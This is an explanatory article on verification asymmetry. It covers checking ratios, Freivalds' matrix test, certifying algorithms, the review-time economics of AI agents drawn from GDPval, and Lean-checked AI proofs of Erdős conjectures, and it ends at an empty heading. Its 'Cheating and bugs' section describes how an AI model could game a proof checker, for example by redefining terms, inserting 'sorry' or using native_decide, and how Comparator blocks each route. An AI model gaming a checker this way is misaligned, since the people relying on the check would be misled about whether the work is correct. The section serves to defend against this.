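# Verification asymmetry: how the cost of checking work limits where AI agents can be deployed

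## What it means for a task to be cheap to check

Verification asymmetry is the difference between the effort needed to do a task and the effort needed to check the result. In the standard example, someone publishes the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Finding the primes from the product is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second. John D. Cook points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that the security of the internet depends on this gap. A related formal question in computer science is the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly can also be solved quickly.

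The idea has a practical use now that people hand work to AI agents. These are programs built on language models that carry out tasks of many steps, such as writing software or searching the web, with little supervision. Agents make mistakes, but in Cook's view an unreliable system is tolerable where checking a solution is far easier than producing one. The effort needed to find the mistakes therefore largely determines which jobs an agent can take on.

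### Costs, verifiers and errors

The *doing cost* of a task is the time or money a competent person spends to complete it unaided. The *checking cost* is the time or money needed to establish whether a finished result is acceptable. The *checking ratio* is the checking cost divided by the doing cost. If a locksmith takes ten minutes to copy a key and testing it in the front door takes ten seconds, the ratio is 10/600, or about 0.02. At a ratio of 1, checking the work takes as much time or money as doing it again.

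A *verifier* is whatever decides whether a result is acceptable. It may be a program, a suite of software tests, a person or another AI system. For a key, it is the lock. The verifier checks the result against a *specification*, which states what a correct result must satisfy, such as "this key opens the front door". Specifications leave things out. A key can meet this one and still not open the garage, which the customer may also have wanted.

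A verifier can make two kinds of error. A *false accept* is a wrong result that the verifier passes, as when a customer tries a bad key in an unlocked door and concludes that it works. A *false reject* is a correct result that the verifier turns down, as when the customer tries a good key upside down and concludes that it doesn't work. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong results that a verifier catches.

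A *silent error* is a wrong result with no sign that anything is wrong, like an alarm clock set for 7 p.m. instead of 7 a.m. *Fail-loud design* means building a workflow so that an error stops the work or raises a noticeable signal, as when an overloaded lift buzzes and doesn't move.

Silent errors are common in the software that agents rely on. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) sent four nearly identical searches to one commercial web service. A search for vice-presidents at firms of a certain size, with the size range written "51,200" as the vendor's format requires, returned 28,417 results. The same search with a hyphen in place of the comma returned 160,884, exactly as many as a search with no size limit. Every reply had a success code and no error message, so an agent could not tell from a reply whether the service had run the search it asked for.

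*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how much the missing signal matters. Kraishan gave six language models multi-step tasks in simulated environments, such as travel booking and a file system, and in most runs made one tool call go wrong. When the tool returned an explicit error, the agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number moved by 20 to 60 percent, they did so in 58.8%. Even the lower figure somewhat overstates how well they detect errors, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials in which Kraishan had tampered with nothing, though some of those trials contained genuine error messages from the environment.

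The same mistake can raise an error on one system and go unreported on another. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) cites a comparison of AI chips in which roughly 1,700 attempts to access data outside the permitted range raised an error on NVIDIA and Intel hardware but not on AMD's. Because reporting depends on the surrounding system, design can change whether a mistake is reported.

### From sudoku to fact-checking

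The AI researcher Jason Wei sorted tasks by how hard they are to check compared with how hard they are to do in his July 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, because the solver has to try many candidates against the constraints. Wei puts the code behind a site like Instagram in the same group, since it takes a team of engineers years to write but any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. However, a visitor can check only the visible parts of the site. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) note in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* that showing code to be free of security holes can require a full audit, even when the code was straightforward to write.

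Other tasks take about as much work to check as to do. Wei's example is adding two 900-digit numbers, where the obvious check is to add them again. There is no shortcut, because a check that skips some digits can miss an error in them, and reading every digit is already most of the work. The same is often true of expert judgement. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) observes that a reviewer needs the same statistical knowledge to verify that an analysis suits the data as was needed to choose the analysis.

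Some results take longer to check than to produce. An essay that takes one hour to write and three hours to fact-check has a checking ratio of 3. Wei gives a more extreme example, a proposed diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a second to state and years to test on a population.

Zeng and colleagues measured how many searches language models need to answer and to check questions from BrowseComp, which Wei counts as easy to check. BrowseComp is a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. One asks for a video game released in 1992 whose series meets several further conditions, such as a fifth instalment that was the first with a Chinese dub. Finding the game means searching widely, while checking a suggested game means looking up each condition. The model GLM-4.5 used 75.3 searches on average to reach an answer and 18.0 to check one, a ratio of 0.24. On GAIA, a set of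 tasks for general assistants, another model, K2, used 6.2 and 5.8, a ratio of 0.94. These ratios leave out the effort a person would need, and they don't show whether the checks were correct. They suggest that how much less searching a check takes depends heavily on how hard the original search was.

Preparation can reduce the work of checking. Wei writes that anybody with an answer key can check the final answer to a competition mathematics problem at a glance, and that a good test suite makes a programming exercise similarly quick to check. The preparation itself takes work, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how often it is reused. A test suite that takes eight hours to write adds 2.4 minutes to each check if it is used on 200 programs, and eight hours if it is used on only one.

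### Verifier's law, and the different question of deployment

Wei's interest is in how AI systems learn. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, receives a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored well; a cheap check supplies the score. He lists five conditions that make a task suitable:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
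3. Many checks can run at the same time.
4. The verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. The check can rank solutions, beyond passing or failing them.

Wei's "verifier's law" states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how well the task meets these conditions, and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to check. Wei measures nothing, so "proportional" is loose. His evidence is that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years satisfy the first four conditions, and that AI has solved most benchmarks so far. But he also remarks that a benchmark that failed those conditions would struggle to become popular. The sample therefore contains few hard-to-check tasks and is weak evidence of how AI would perform on them. It is easier to accept that tasks meeting the conditions help training by providing more usable feedback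 per hour than that the relationship is strictly proportional.

Once a trained agent is deployed, the question becomes how much time, money and effort it takes to find out whether a result that somebody intends to use is good. Some criteria on the list matter less here. A firm that wants one engineering plan does not need thousands of simultaneous checks, and a check that lasts a day may be worthwhile if the plan would take a month to write. People still need to agree on what counts as good, and the verdict still needs to track quality.

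The larger difference is that the answers available in training are missing in deployment. In *Rethinking Verifiability*, Yegon Kim again uses competition mathematics as the example. A trainer has the true answers, so checking takes no effort, but verifying a bare final answer to a new problem without them is almost as hard as solving it. A model's work can therefore be easy to check in training but hard to check in deployment. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that automation is safe only if there is an affordable way to check the outcome, though users need not understand how the agent reached it.

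### Freivalds' test for a matrix product

The checking ratio of a task depends on the best known check, which can be much better than the obvious one. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that checks the product of two large matrices (square grids of numbers) with much less work than computing it. Zeng and colleagues wrongly give this product as an example of something that takes about as much work to confirm as to compute.

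Suppose an untrusted source claims that C is the product of A and B, where all three matrices have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Computing the product the ordinary way takes 10^9 multiplications, 1,000 for each of its million entries. Freivalds' verifier instead draws a column x of 1,000 random entries, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, then computes Bx, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with Cx. That requires multiplying a matrix by a column three times, at a million multiplications each, for about 3 million in all.

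If C is the true product, the two columns agree whatever x is, so the test never rejects a correct answer. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has at least one non-zero entry, say in row i and column j. Suppose every entry of x except the jth has already been chosen. Entry i of Dx then equals some number s if the jth entry of x is 0, and s plus the non-zero entry of D if it is 1. These two values differ, so at most one is zero, and the random choice of the jth entry lets the test catch the error at least half the time.

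In this small example, the chance of missing an error is exactly one half. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The true product has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but suppose the source delivers a matrix C with 13 in place of 12. With x = (0, 1), the verifier computes A(Bx) = (6, 12) and Cx = (6, 13), and rejects C. It also rejects C with x = (1, 1). With x = (1, 0) or (0, 0), the two results agree, so the verifier misses the error for two of the four choices of x.

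One test on the large matrices has a checking ratio of 0.003 and a detection rate of at least one half. Twenty independent tests take about 60 million multiplications, a ratio of 0.06. The probability that all twenty miss a wrong product is at most 1 in 2^20, or less than one in a million.

A fixed check accepts some wrong answers every time. Schools used to teach "casting out nines" for multiplication, in which you add up the digits of each number until one digit remains, then see whether those digits multiply correctly. For 12 × 34 = 408, the factors reduce to 3 and 7, their product 21 reduces to 3, and 408 also reduces to 3. But so does 480, or any other rearrangement of those digits, so the check would accept those too. Because Freivalds' test uses a random x, its guarantee covers every wrong C, including one built to deceive, provided that the verifier draws x after receiving C.

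The guarantee also assumes exact arithmetic. Computers usually round, so two correct calculations may differ slightly. The specification then needs a tolerance, which brings back some risk of accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a correct one. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on handing a language model's computation to an outside machine, points out that the test saves no work for the product of a matrix and a single column, because computing the answer directly takes no more work than the test.

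### Results that carry their own evidence

Freivalds' verifier needs only the answer from the source. Often the source can make a result easy to check by delivering extra material with it, called a *witness*. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2011) call a procedure a "certifying algorithm" if it produces a witness with every output for a simple separate program, the checker, to examine.

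One of their examples amounts to a seating problem. Given a list of guests and the pairs who quarrel, can a host divide everyone between two tables so that no quarrelling pair sits together? An ordinary program answers yes or no, and the host has to trust it. A certifying program that answers yes also supplies the seating plan, and the host checks that it separates every quarrelling pair. If it answers no, it supplies a ring of quarrels with an odd number of people, such as Ann with Ben, Ben with Carl, and Carl with Ann. The tables would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number of people. The host doesn't need to know the theorem that every impossible guest list contains an odd ring, because this ring is enough to show that no seating plan works.

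The case for witnesses grew out of a bug in the programming library LEDA. In 1991 LEDA gained a test for whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines. The underlying method had a sound mathematical proof, but two years later a researcher sent the developers a network that the program had wrongly rejected, along with a drawing of it without crossings. They needed some days to find the programming mistake. Their repaired version supported each "no" with a witness, a forbidden sub-network whose presence rules out such a drawing. It was much slower at first because the witness took longer to compute than the answer, but a version as fast as the original came later.

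A witness can fail its check even when the answer is right. McConnell and colleagues have the user reject the output anyway, accepting some false rejections in exchange for confidence in the outputs that pass. They also prove that nearly any program with a formal proof of correctness can in principle be made to supply witnesses without becoming much slower. However, they call the construction artificial and regard finding natural witnesses as the real challenge.

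### When nobody knows the right answer

When a task has neither an answer key nor a witness, checking it runs into what software testers call the oracle problem. An oracle is whatever tells them the correct output of a program, and the problem is the difficulty of obtaining one. Weyuker (1982) pointed out in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* that for some programs nobody can say what the right output is. People often write a program precisely because they have no other way to get the answer.

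Cem Kaner, a teacher of software testing, describes in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* how testers rely on partial oracles, which are checks that catch some wrong answers but not all. Few people know offhand what 1.465732 × 2.74312 is, but anybody can reject an answer of 7,000,000. An American postal code with seven digits is wrong whatever the address. Checks like these take so little effort that they can be run on every output, and a workflow can stop and report the failure when an output doesn't pass. However, a tester in a hurry might well accept 5 as the answer to that multiplication, which should be about 4.

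Comparing a program's output with a known answer checks only part of what the program did. Kaner relays the tester Doug Hoffman's argument that nobody can fully specify the state in which a program should leave a machine. A program that adds 2 and 2 and reports 4 may still have taken ten hours, deleted a file, or sent an email that nobody asked for.

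## When reviewing an agent's work costs less than doing it

For much office work, the only check is a person reading the result. A program can reject a spreadsheet that won't open or a total with too many digits, but it can't check whether a sales presentation suits the customer. Anyone who has an AI agent make the presentation therefore has to count the reviewer's time too. An agent that finishes in five minutes may save no time if its work takes hours to review and often needs redoing.

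In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI measured these times. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience contributed 1,320 tasks, such as building a spreadsheet or a slide deck, based on their own work in 44 occupations. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a professional's version with an AI model's without being told which was which. The style sometimes revealed the model anyway; for example, xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

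Professionals needed 404 minutes on average to do one of the 220 tasks, and experts needed 109 minutes to review a model's attempt, so the checking ratio is 109/404, or 0.27. The models did the tasks in minutes. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, was 90 times faster than the professionals, or about four and a half minutes per task.

### One try or several

Suppose a professional asks the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. Call the model's time M, the review time R and the professional's own time H. The *win rate* w is the share of comparisons in which the graders preferred the model's work or thought it as good as the professional's. Every task costs M + R, and a share 1 − w of them costs H as well, so the average time is

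M + R + (1 − w)H.

GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%, so a person would have to redo the task 61% of the time. The model takes 4.5 minutes, reviewing its work takes 109, and doing the task by hand takes 404. The average is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which saves 44 minutes over doing the task by hand.

The professional could instead keep asking until the model produces something acceptable. Call the average total time T. Each try costs M + R, and with probability 1 − w the professional is back at the start with the same T still to come. So T = M + R + (1 − w)T, which gives

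T = (M + R)/w.

For GPT-5 that is 113.5/0.39, or about 291 minutes. Someone who switches to doing the task by hand after two failures takes about 333 minutes on average, which is between the two results.

Patwardhan and colleagues applied both formulas to four OpenAI models. The last three columns give speed relative to a professional working unaided, so a number below 1 means using the model is slower.

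| Model | Win rate | Before review | One try, then by hand | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o was the fastest of the four models when review time was left out, but the only one where using it wasted time once review was included. It fails seven times out of eight, so a professional who keeps trying until it succeeds needs eight attempts on average and spends almost 15 hours reviewing them.

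The comparison is slightly more favorable in money, because reviewing cost $86 per task and doing the work cost $361, a ratio of 0.24. GPT-5 was 1.18 times cheaper with one try and 1.63 times cheaper with repeated tries. Running the model cost about 76 cents per task, less than 1% of the cost of an attempt.

This gives some support to a remark by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) reports him saying that customers should look at the price per task and ignore the price per token (the unit of text by which AI companies charge). An expensive model that gets the work right the first time can cost less than a cheap one that needs many retries and corrections. In GDPval, though, the reviewer's wages make up nearly all of the price per task, and a better model reduces them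 only by needing fewer attempts or producing work that is quicker to check.

### The break-even win rate

One try pays if M + R + (1 − w)H is less than H. Rearranging gives

w > (M + R)/H.

For GPT-5, (M + R)/H is 113.5/404, or about 28%. Repeated tries have the same break-even point, because (M + R)/w is less than H exactly when w is greater than (M + R)/H. Each try takes M + R and has a chance w of saving H, so if the first try is worth making, another is worth making after a failure, provided w hasn't changed. When a try isn't worth making, repeating it only loses more time, which is why GPT-4o's speed falls from 0.87 to 0.46.

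The break-even win rate depends mostly on how long the review takes. If reviewing a task took 10 minutes instead of 109, GPT-5 would need a win rate of only about 4%. Even GPT-4o, which is wrong seven times out of eight, would then be useful. A professional who kept trying would need eight attempts on average, at about 11 minutes each, and would finish in 90 minutes, 4.5 times faster than by hand.

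At the other extreme, suppose reviewing the work takes as long as doing it, so R = H. Even with a perfect agent (w = 1), each task then takes M + H, which is more than H. Checking everything the agent does therefore can't save time at any win rate. The only ways to save time are to find a quicker check or leave some of the work unchecked.

That result assumes that nobody would have reviewed the professional's work. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out such reviews, though they note that supervisors commonly do them. If all work gets the same review, whoever produced it, doing the task by hand takes H + R, and so does redoing it after a failed attempt. Trying the agent once then saves time if w exceeds (M + R)/(H + R). In GDPval this lowers the break-even w from 28% to about 22%. If R equals H, the break-even is just over 50%, so an agent can save time even on work that takes as long to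 check as to do, provided somebody was going to check it anyway. This applies to a law firm where a partner reads every contract a junior drafts, but usually not to a freelance bookkeeper who works alone.

### Newer models

The newest model in the table is GPT-5, from 2025, and the best win rates have more than doubled since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking won or tied 70.9% of its comparisons with professionals. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the rate was 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

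Counting ties as wins changes the win rate somewhat. Patwardhan and colleagues define w as the share of clear wins, but their 39.0% for GPT-5 is closer to the 38.8% that OpenAI later gave for wins and ties together than to its 35.5% for clear wins. Including ties seems right for this purpose, since a professional who gets a draft as good as their own has no reason to redo it. On clear wins alone, GPT-5.2's rate falls to 49.8%.

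Newer models also appear to take longer. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 is more than 11 times as fast as professionals, which means it takes up to 37 minutes per task. With M = 37 and the original 109 minutes for review, a professional using GPT-5.2 is 1.53 times as fast as one working alone with one try, and 1.97 times as fast with repeated tries. If GPT-5.5 also takes 37 minutes, its 84.9% score raises those figures to 1.95 and 2.35. These figures assume the professional waits while the model works. A professional who does something else during that time would be about 2.4 times as fast with one try of GPT-5.5 and 3.1 times as fast with repeated tries.

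Review now takes up most of the total time. A professional who gives GPT-5.5 one try at a task spends 109 minutes on review and an average of 61 redoing failures. Even if the model never failed and took no time, review would still take 109 minutes, so the professional could be at most 3.7 times faster. That limit is one divided by the checking ratio. Halving the review time would save 54 minutes per task, almost as much as removing every failure.

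The 109 minutes may now be too high or too low for newer models. Better drafts contain fewer mistakes for a reviewer to write down and argue about, but the mistakes that remain may be harder to spot. Formatting was the most common reason GPT-5 lost a comparison, and a reviewer can often see formatting problems at a glance. But all of the 2025 models sometimes invented data or miscalculated, and finding a wrong figure usually means going back to the source.

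Later announcements don't allow the same calculation. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives the model's score on GDPval-AA v2, a version of the test that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs. The score is an Elo rating, as used to rank chess players. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that a panel of judges compares models with each other, and that the scale is tied to one particular model's score. The rating shows which model does better work, but not how often that work matches a professional's.

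Even on that scale, progress hasn't been steady. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, that means Astra would win about 44 of 100 comparisons with Sol. TechRepublic noted that OpenAI had left GDPval out of the Astra launch. OpenAI has since moved to a second version of GDPval with longer projects, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 6.2 points above its predecessor on that version.

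Win rates this high also depend on the choice of tasks. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) presents a benchmark of difficult work in areas such as chip design, law and materials science, on which the best model scores 12%. If that score meant that 12% of its results were usable, using the model would save time only if reviewing each result took less than 12% of the time needed to do the work. It is hard to see how anyone could review a chip design that quickly without good automatic tests.

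### How far to trust the averages

The 28% break-even is approximate. The professionals estimated their own times, and although other reviewers checked and corrected those estimates, Patwardhan and colleagues accept that they could still be too high or too low. Elsewhere in the paper, they report a mean time of 9.49 hours (569 minutes) for the same 220 tasks. Using that number for H would lower GPT-5's break-even to about 20%.

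The review time is also uncertain. Software timed the experts the first time they graded a question, when they were comparing at least two pieces of work, whereas an office reviewer reads only one. If they spent half of the 109 minutes on the other version, the break-even for GPT-5 would be about 15%. But the experts could also compare the model's work with a professional's finished version, which makes omissions much easier to notice.

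Patwardhan and colleagues think their formula for repeated tries underestimates the savings from using models, because in practice a professional adjusts the request after a bad result, so the next attempt is more likely to succeed, and reviews get faster with practice. But the formula also uses one average win rate for all tasks, which overestimates the savings. Suppose an agent succeeds 68% of the time on half of the tasks and 10% of the time on the other half, for an average of 39%. Trying until it succeeds takes about 167 minutes on an easy task and 1,135 on a hard one. The average is 651 minutes, far longer than doing every task by hand. A sensible person would give up on the hard tasks after one or two failures, if they could tell which ones were hard.

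The one-try formula also underestimates the time spent redoing tasks because it relies on averages. Win rates were highest on tasks of under two hours and declined steadily as the tasks got longer, so the tasks that a professional has to redo are longer than average, and the redoing takes more than (1 − w) × 404 minutes. Short tasks aren't necessarily the best ones to hand over, though, because they also offer less time to save. On a task that takes two hours by hand, a review of 109 minutes would need a win rate of about 95% to save time. The break-even rate has to be worked out for each task, and the study's averages aren't enough to do that.

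The formulas also leave out the time needed to explain the task. GDPval's requests are unusually complete, specifying where to find the data and how to format the result. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5's work got worse, and it struggled most with working out the missing context. If a professional spends time S writing a good request, one try saves time only if w exceeds (S + M + R)/H. For GPT-5, spending half an hour on the request raises the break-even value of w from 28% to about 36%, and spending 44 minutes eliminates the time saved.

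Some of the work that lost its comparison was still usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked another group of experts to rate the GPT-5 work that had lost. The experts most often rated it "acceptable but subpar". In about 23% of the ratings they judged the model's version better after all, and in about 29% they called it bad or catastrophic. Since GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, roughly 18% of all its work was unfit for use. A professional who accepts anything usable would redo only that 18% and work about 2.2 times faster than unaided, compared with 1.12 times for one who insists on work as good as their own.

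Much of the time lost to failures may also be easy to recover. More than half of the PDF files that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues eliminated them with a prompt telling the model to convert its files to images and inspect them before delivery. The prompt raised the win rate by five percentage points, which saves about 20 minutes per task by the one-try formula.

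### Errors that the reviewer misses

The calculation so far counts only the time spent reviewing a failed attempt and redoing the task, which assumes the reviewer catches every failure. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't count catastrophic mistakes, which can be disproportionately expensive. A wrong figure in a tender might lose the firm the contract, or win it at a ruinously low price.

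Let L be the average loss from an error that reaches the person relying on the work, measured in the same units as H. Let p be the probability that the agent's result has no such error. This is a different question from w, since a dull slide deck can lose to a professional's without containing any mistakes. If nobody reviews the result, the average cost is M + (1 − p)L. That is less than H only if

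p > 1 − (H − M)/L.

If M is small and an error costs 100 times H, the agent has to be right more than 99% of the time. The threshold rises to 99.9% if an error costs 1,000 times H and falls to 50% if it costs twice H. This is why people let an agent suggest restaurants unsupervised but don't let it file their tax returns, even if it is equally good at both.

GPT-5's record gives a rough idea of the risk in office work. The experts rated about 3% of its losing work as catastrophic, meaning that using it would do real harm, such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud. That is about one in 55 of all the tasks it delivered. If nobody reviewed the work and the merely bad results cost nothing, the saving on a $361 task would vanish once the average catastrophe cost more than about $20,000. Some catastrophic errors, such as a wrong medical diagnosis, could easily cost more.

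A reviewer reduces the loss without removing it. Let d be the reviewer's detection rate. Ignoring false rejects, which would add some unnecessary redoing, the average cost is

M + R + (1 − p)dH + (1 − p)(1 − d)L.

The third term pays for redoing the errors that the reviewer catches, and the last is the loss from those that get through.

Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time, which is plausible for simple requests. OpenAI found no errors in 93.9% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers to a set of ChatGPT queries when the model could search the web, although OpenAI used other AI models to look for the errors. Suppose also that R is 0.27H, as in GDPval, and L is 100H, ignoring M. If reviewers catch 95% of the agent's errors, review costs 0.27H, redoing the work costs about 0.1H and missed errors cost 0.5H. The total is about 0.87H, a small saving. If they catch only 50%, missed errors alone cost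 5H and the total is about 5.3H. Using the agent breaks even when reviewers catch about 94% of its errors.

The agent and the review time are the same in both cases. A hurried reviewer, or one who has come to trust the agent, could turn a 13% saving into a cost more than five times that of doing the work by hand. When mistakes cause large losses, spending longer on each review can therefore be cheaper. If raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% doubled the review time to 0.54H, the total would still fall from 0.87H to about 0.74H.

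GDPval gives some reason to doubt that a 95% detection rate is normal, though it doesn't measure detection directly. When two experts graded the same comparison, they agreed 71% of the time. If every comparison had a right answer and the experts erred independently, each was right about 82% of the time. A detection rate of 82% would put the total in the example at about 2.2H. That rate is probably too low, because experts can reasonably disagree about which of two good presentations is better and still both notice a wrong sum. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a reviewer who reads a document for an hour or two will find nearly everything wrong with it.

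The comparison so far has assumed that professionals never make mistakes. Suppose that they make an equally costly error once in 200 tasks. Doing the task by hand then costs H + 0.005 × 100H, or 1.5H. Using the agent with a 95% detection rate costs about 0.91H, including the errors professionals make when they redo its work. Slightly more errors get through with the agent, but the savings in labor outweigh their cost. So whether the agent is worth using depends on how often professionals make mistakes, and many firms have never measured that.

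Review stops being worthwhile once the agent is accurate enough. Reviewing one result costs R and saves, on average, (1 − p)d(L − H). With the same loss of 100H and a detection rate of 95%, and assuming the professional makes no errors, working by hand is cheapest while the agent is right less than about 88% of the time. Reviewing everything is cheapest from there up to about 99.7%. Above that, using the agent's work without review is cheapest, because errors are so rare that finding them costs more than leaving them in.

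Few firms would know when they had reached that point, however. To be 95% confident that an agent errs in no more than one task in 100, a firm has to see about 300 results in a row without an error. Reviewing 300 tasks at 109 minutes each takes 545 hours, and if the reviewer misses some errors, the firm has to check more tasks. A new version of the agent may behave differently, and then the firm has to start the count again.

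## Mathematical proofs that a computer can check

Experts took 109 minutes per task to review work in GDPval, but checking a mathematical proof can take no human time. A computer can check the proof if somebody writes it in a language precise enough for a program to follow, such as Lean. Lean comes with a *proof assistant*, software that checks every step and marks any that doesn't follow from the ones before.

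### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains the statement of a theorem and a proof written as code. This one proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_plus_even (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨r, hr⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨r + s, by omega⟩
```

The first line states that if a and b are even natural numbers, then a + b is even. The other three lines are the proof. In Mathlib, the library of definitions and theorems that Lean users share, a number is even if it equals some number added to itself. The second line gives the name r to the number for which a = r + r, and the third gives the name s to the number for which b = s + s. The last line gives r + s as the number that equals a + b when added to itself, and calls a small program, omega, to work out the arithmetic.

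Lean expands this into a much longer proof that spells out every logical step. A program called the *kernel* then checks that each step follows one of a small set of rules and that the steps end at the stated theorem. It accepts or rejects the proof as a whole.

Suppose the author writes r × s instead of r + s. If a is 2 and b is 4, then r is 1 and s is 2, and r × s added to itself gives 4 instead of 6. No valid steps lead to a false equation, so Lean reports an error at that line. The kernel checks only the steps, so it doesn't matter whether the author is a professor, a student or an AI model. The kernel doesn't rely on omega either, so it would reject a faulty argument that a bug in omega produced. The expanded proof is a witness, like the seating plan for quarrelling guests.

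### Two solutions from 68 attempts

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, used Lean to test whether AI models can solve open problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied and that nobody had settled by August 2026. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with one attempt per conjecture and a limit of $300 or 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two, for $218 and $247, and the other four models settled none.

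An assistant that failed at 66 of 68 office tasks would be useless, because someone would have to read all 68 results to find the two good ones. At a success rate of 2 in 68, the formula for repeated tries, (M + R)/w, makes the cost per solution 34 times the cost of one attempt and its review. Here the review cost R is practically zero, so a solution costs at most 34 × $300, or $10,200. If a mathematician had to spend ten hours at $100 an hour reviewing each attempt, that would add $34,000.

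The actual cost was higher. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI metered Astra's spending at an older model's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. The attempts that ran out of budget had therefore used $545 to $572 each. Astra also disproved a third conjecture for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom don't count this result because it exceeded the limit. In total, the run cost about $37,000 and produced three solutions, or roughly $12,000 each.

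They then made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, Astra settled five of the 68 conjectures for more than $220,000 in computing, or about $44,000 per conjecture settled. The 172 completed attempts on 56 of the other conjectures produced nothing, and nobody had to read them to know that they had failed.

Written proofs take far more human work to check. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet published. Thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each, so they wrote between 78 and 117 reports. Every new AI system would require another set of reviews. OpenAI, which entered an earlier round, concedes in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without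 expert review. However, the second-round referees also assessed things that Lean does not check, such as whether the argument was new and clearly explained.

Lean can also check answers that nobody could check by trying them out. The conjecture that Astra disproved for $405 concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 qualifies, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, which has a smaller largest member. Anyone can check either set by adding up its 16 subsets. Erdős thought that the largest member of such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as you like if n is large enough, but the proof doesn't indicate how large. There is no particular set to add up, so the only way to check the claim is to check the argument.

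A rejection is less informative, because a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, which amounts to a false reject. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an extreme case. An OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture, about points at equal distances in the plane, in 18 pages of ordinary mathematical prose. The later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument used a deep theorem that Mathlib didn't yet contain. Astra may therefore have solved more of the 68 problems than its score shows.

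### Cheating and bugs

An AI model might look for a way around a checker. Epoch AI accepted a proof only if it passed Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. Only the text of the proof leaves the model's computer, so the model gains nothing by tampering with its own copy of Lean. Comparator then checks that the theorem and every definition it depends on match a trusted copy. Without that check, a model could redefine "prime" so that a conjecture about primes became trivial.

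Comparator also rejects a proof that assumes anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out "sorry", a placeholder that lets an author leave a gap in a proof. Finally, Comparator rechecks the whole proof with the kernel, because Lean has a setting that turns the kernel off. No person helped decide whether a proof was correct, though Bloom read the five solutions afterwards and wrote informal explanations of them.

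The result still depends on the kernel, Comparator and the sealed environment Comparator runs in. Epoch AI says that Lean surely has bugs, but expects wrongly accepted proofs to be exceedingly rare and fairly easy to recognise. Lean has a shortcut called "native_decide", which uses Lean's compiler instead of the kernel for a calculation, and there are known ways to make it accept false statements. Comparator rejects any proof that uses it.

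Running several checkers reduces the risk from a bug in any one of them. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the proof is 17 million lines long, and that independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers within a day. A false step would get through only if every checker had a bug that accepted it. That is much less likely than a bug in one checker, although checkers that share code or ideas can share mistakes.

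### What the formal statement means

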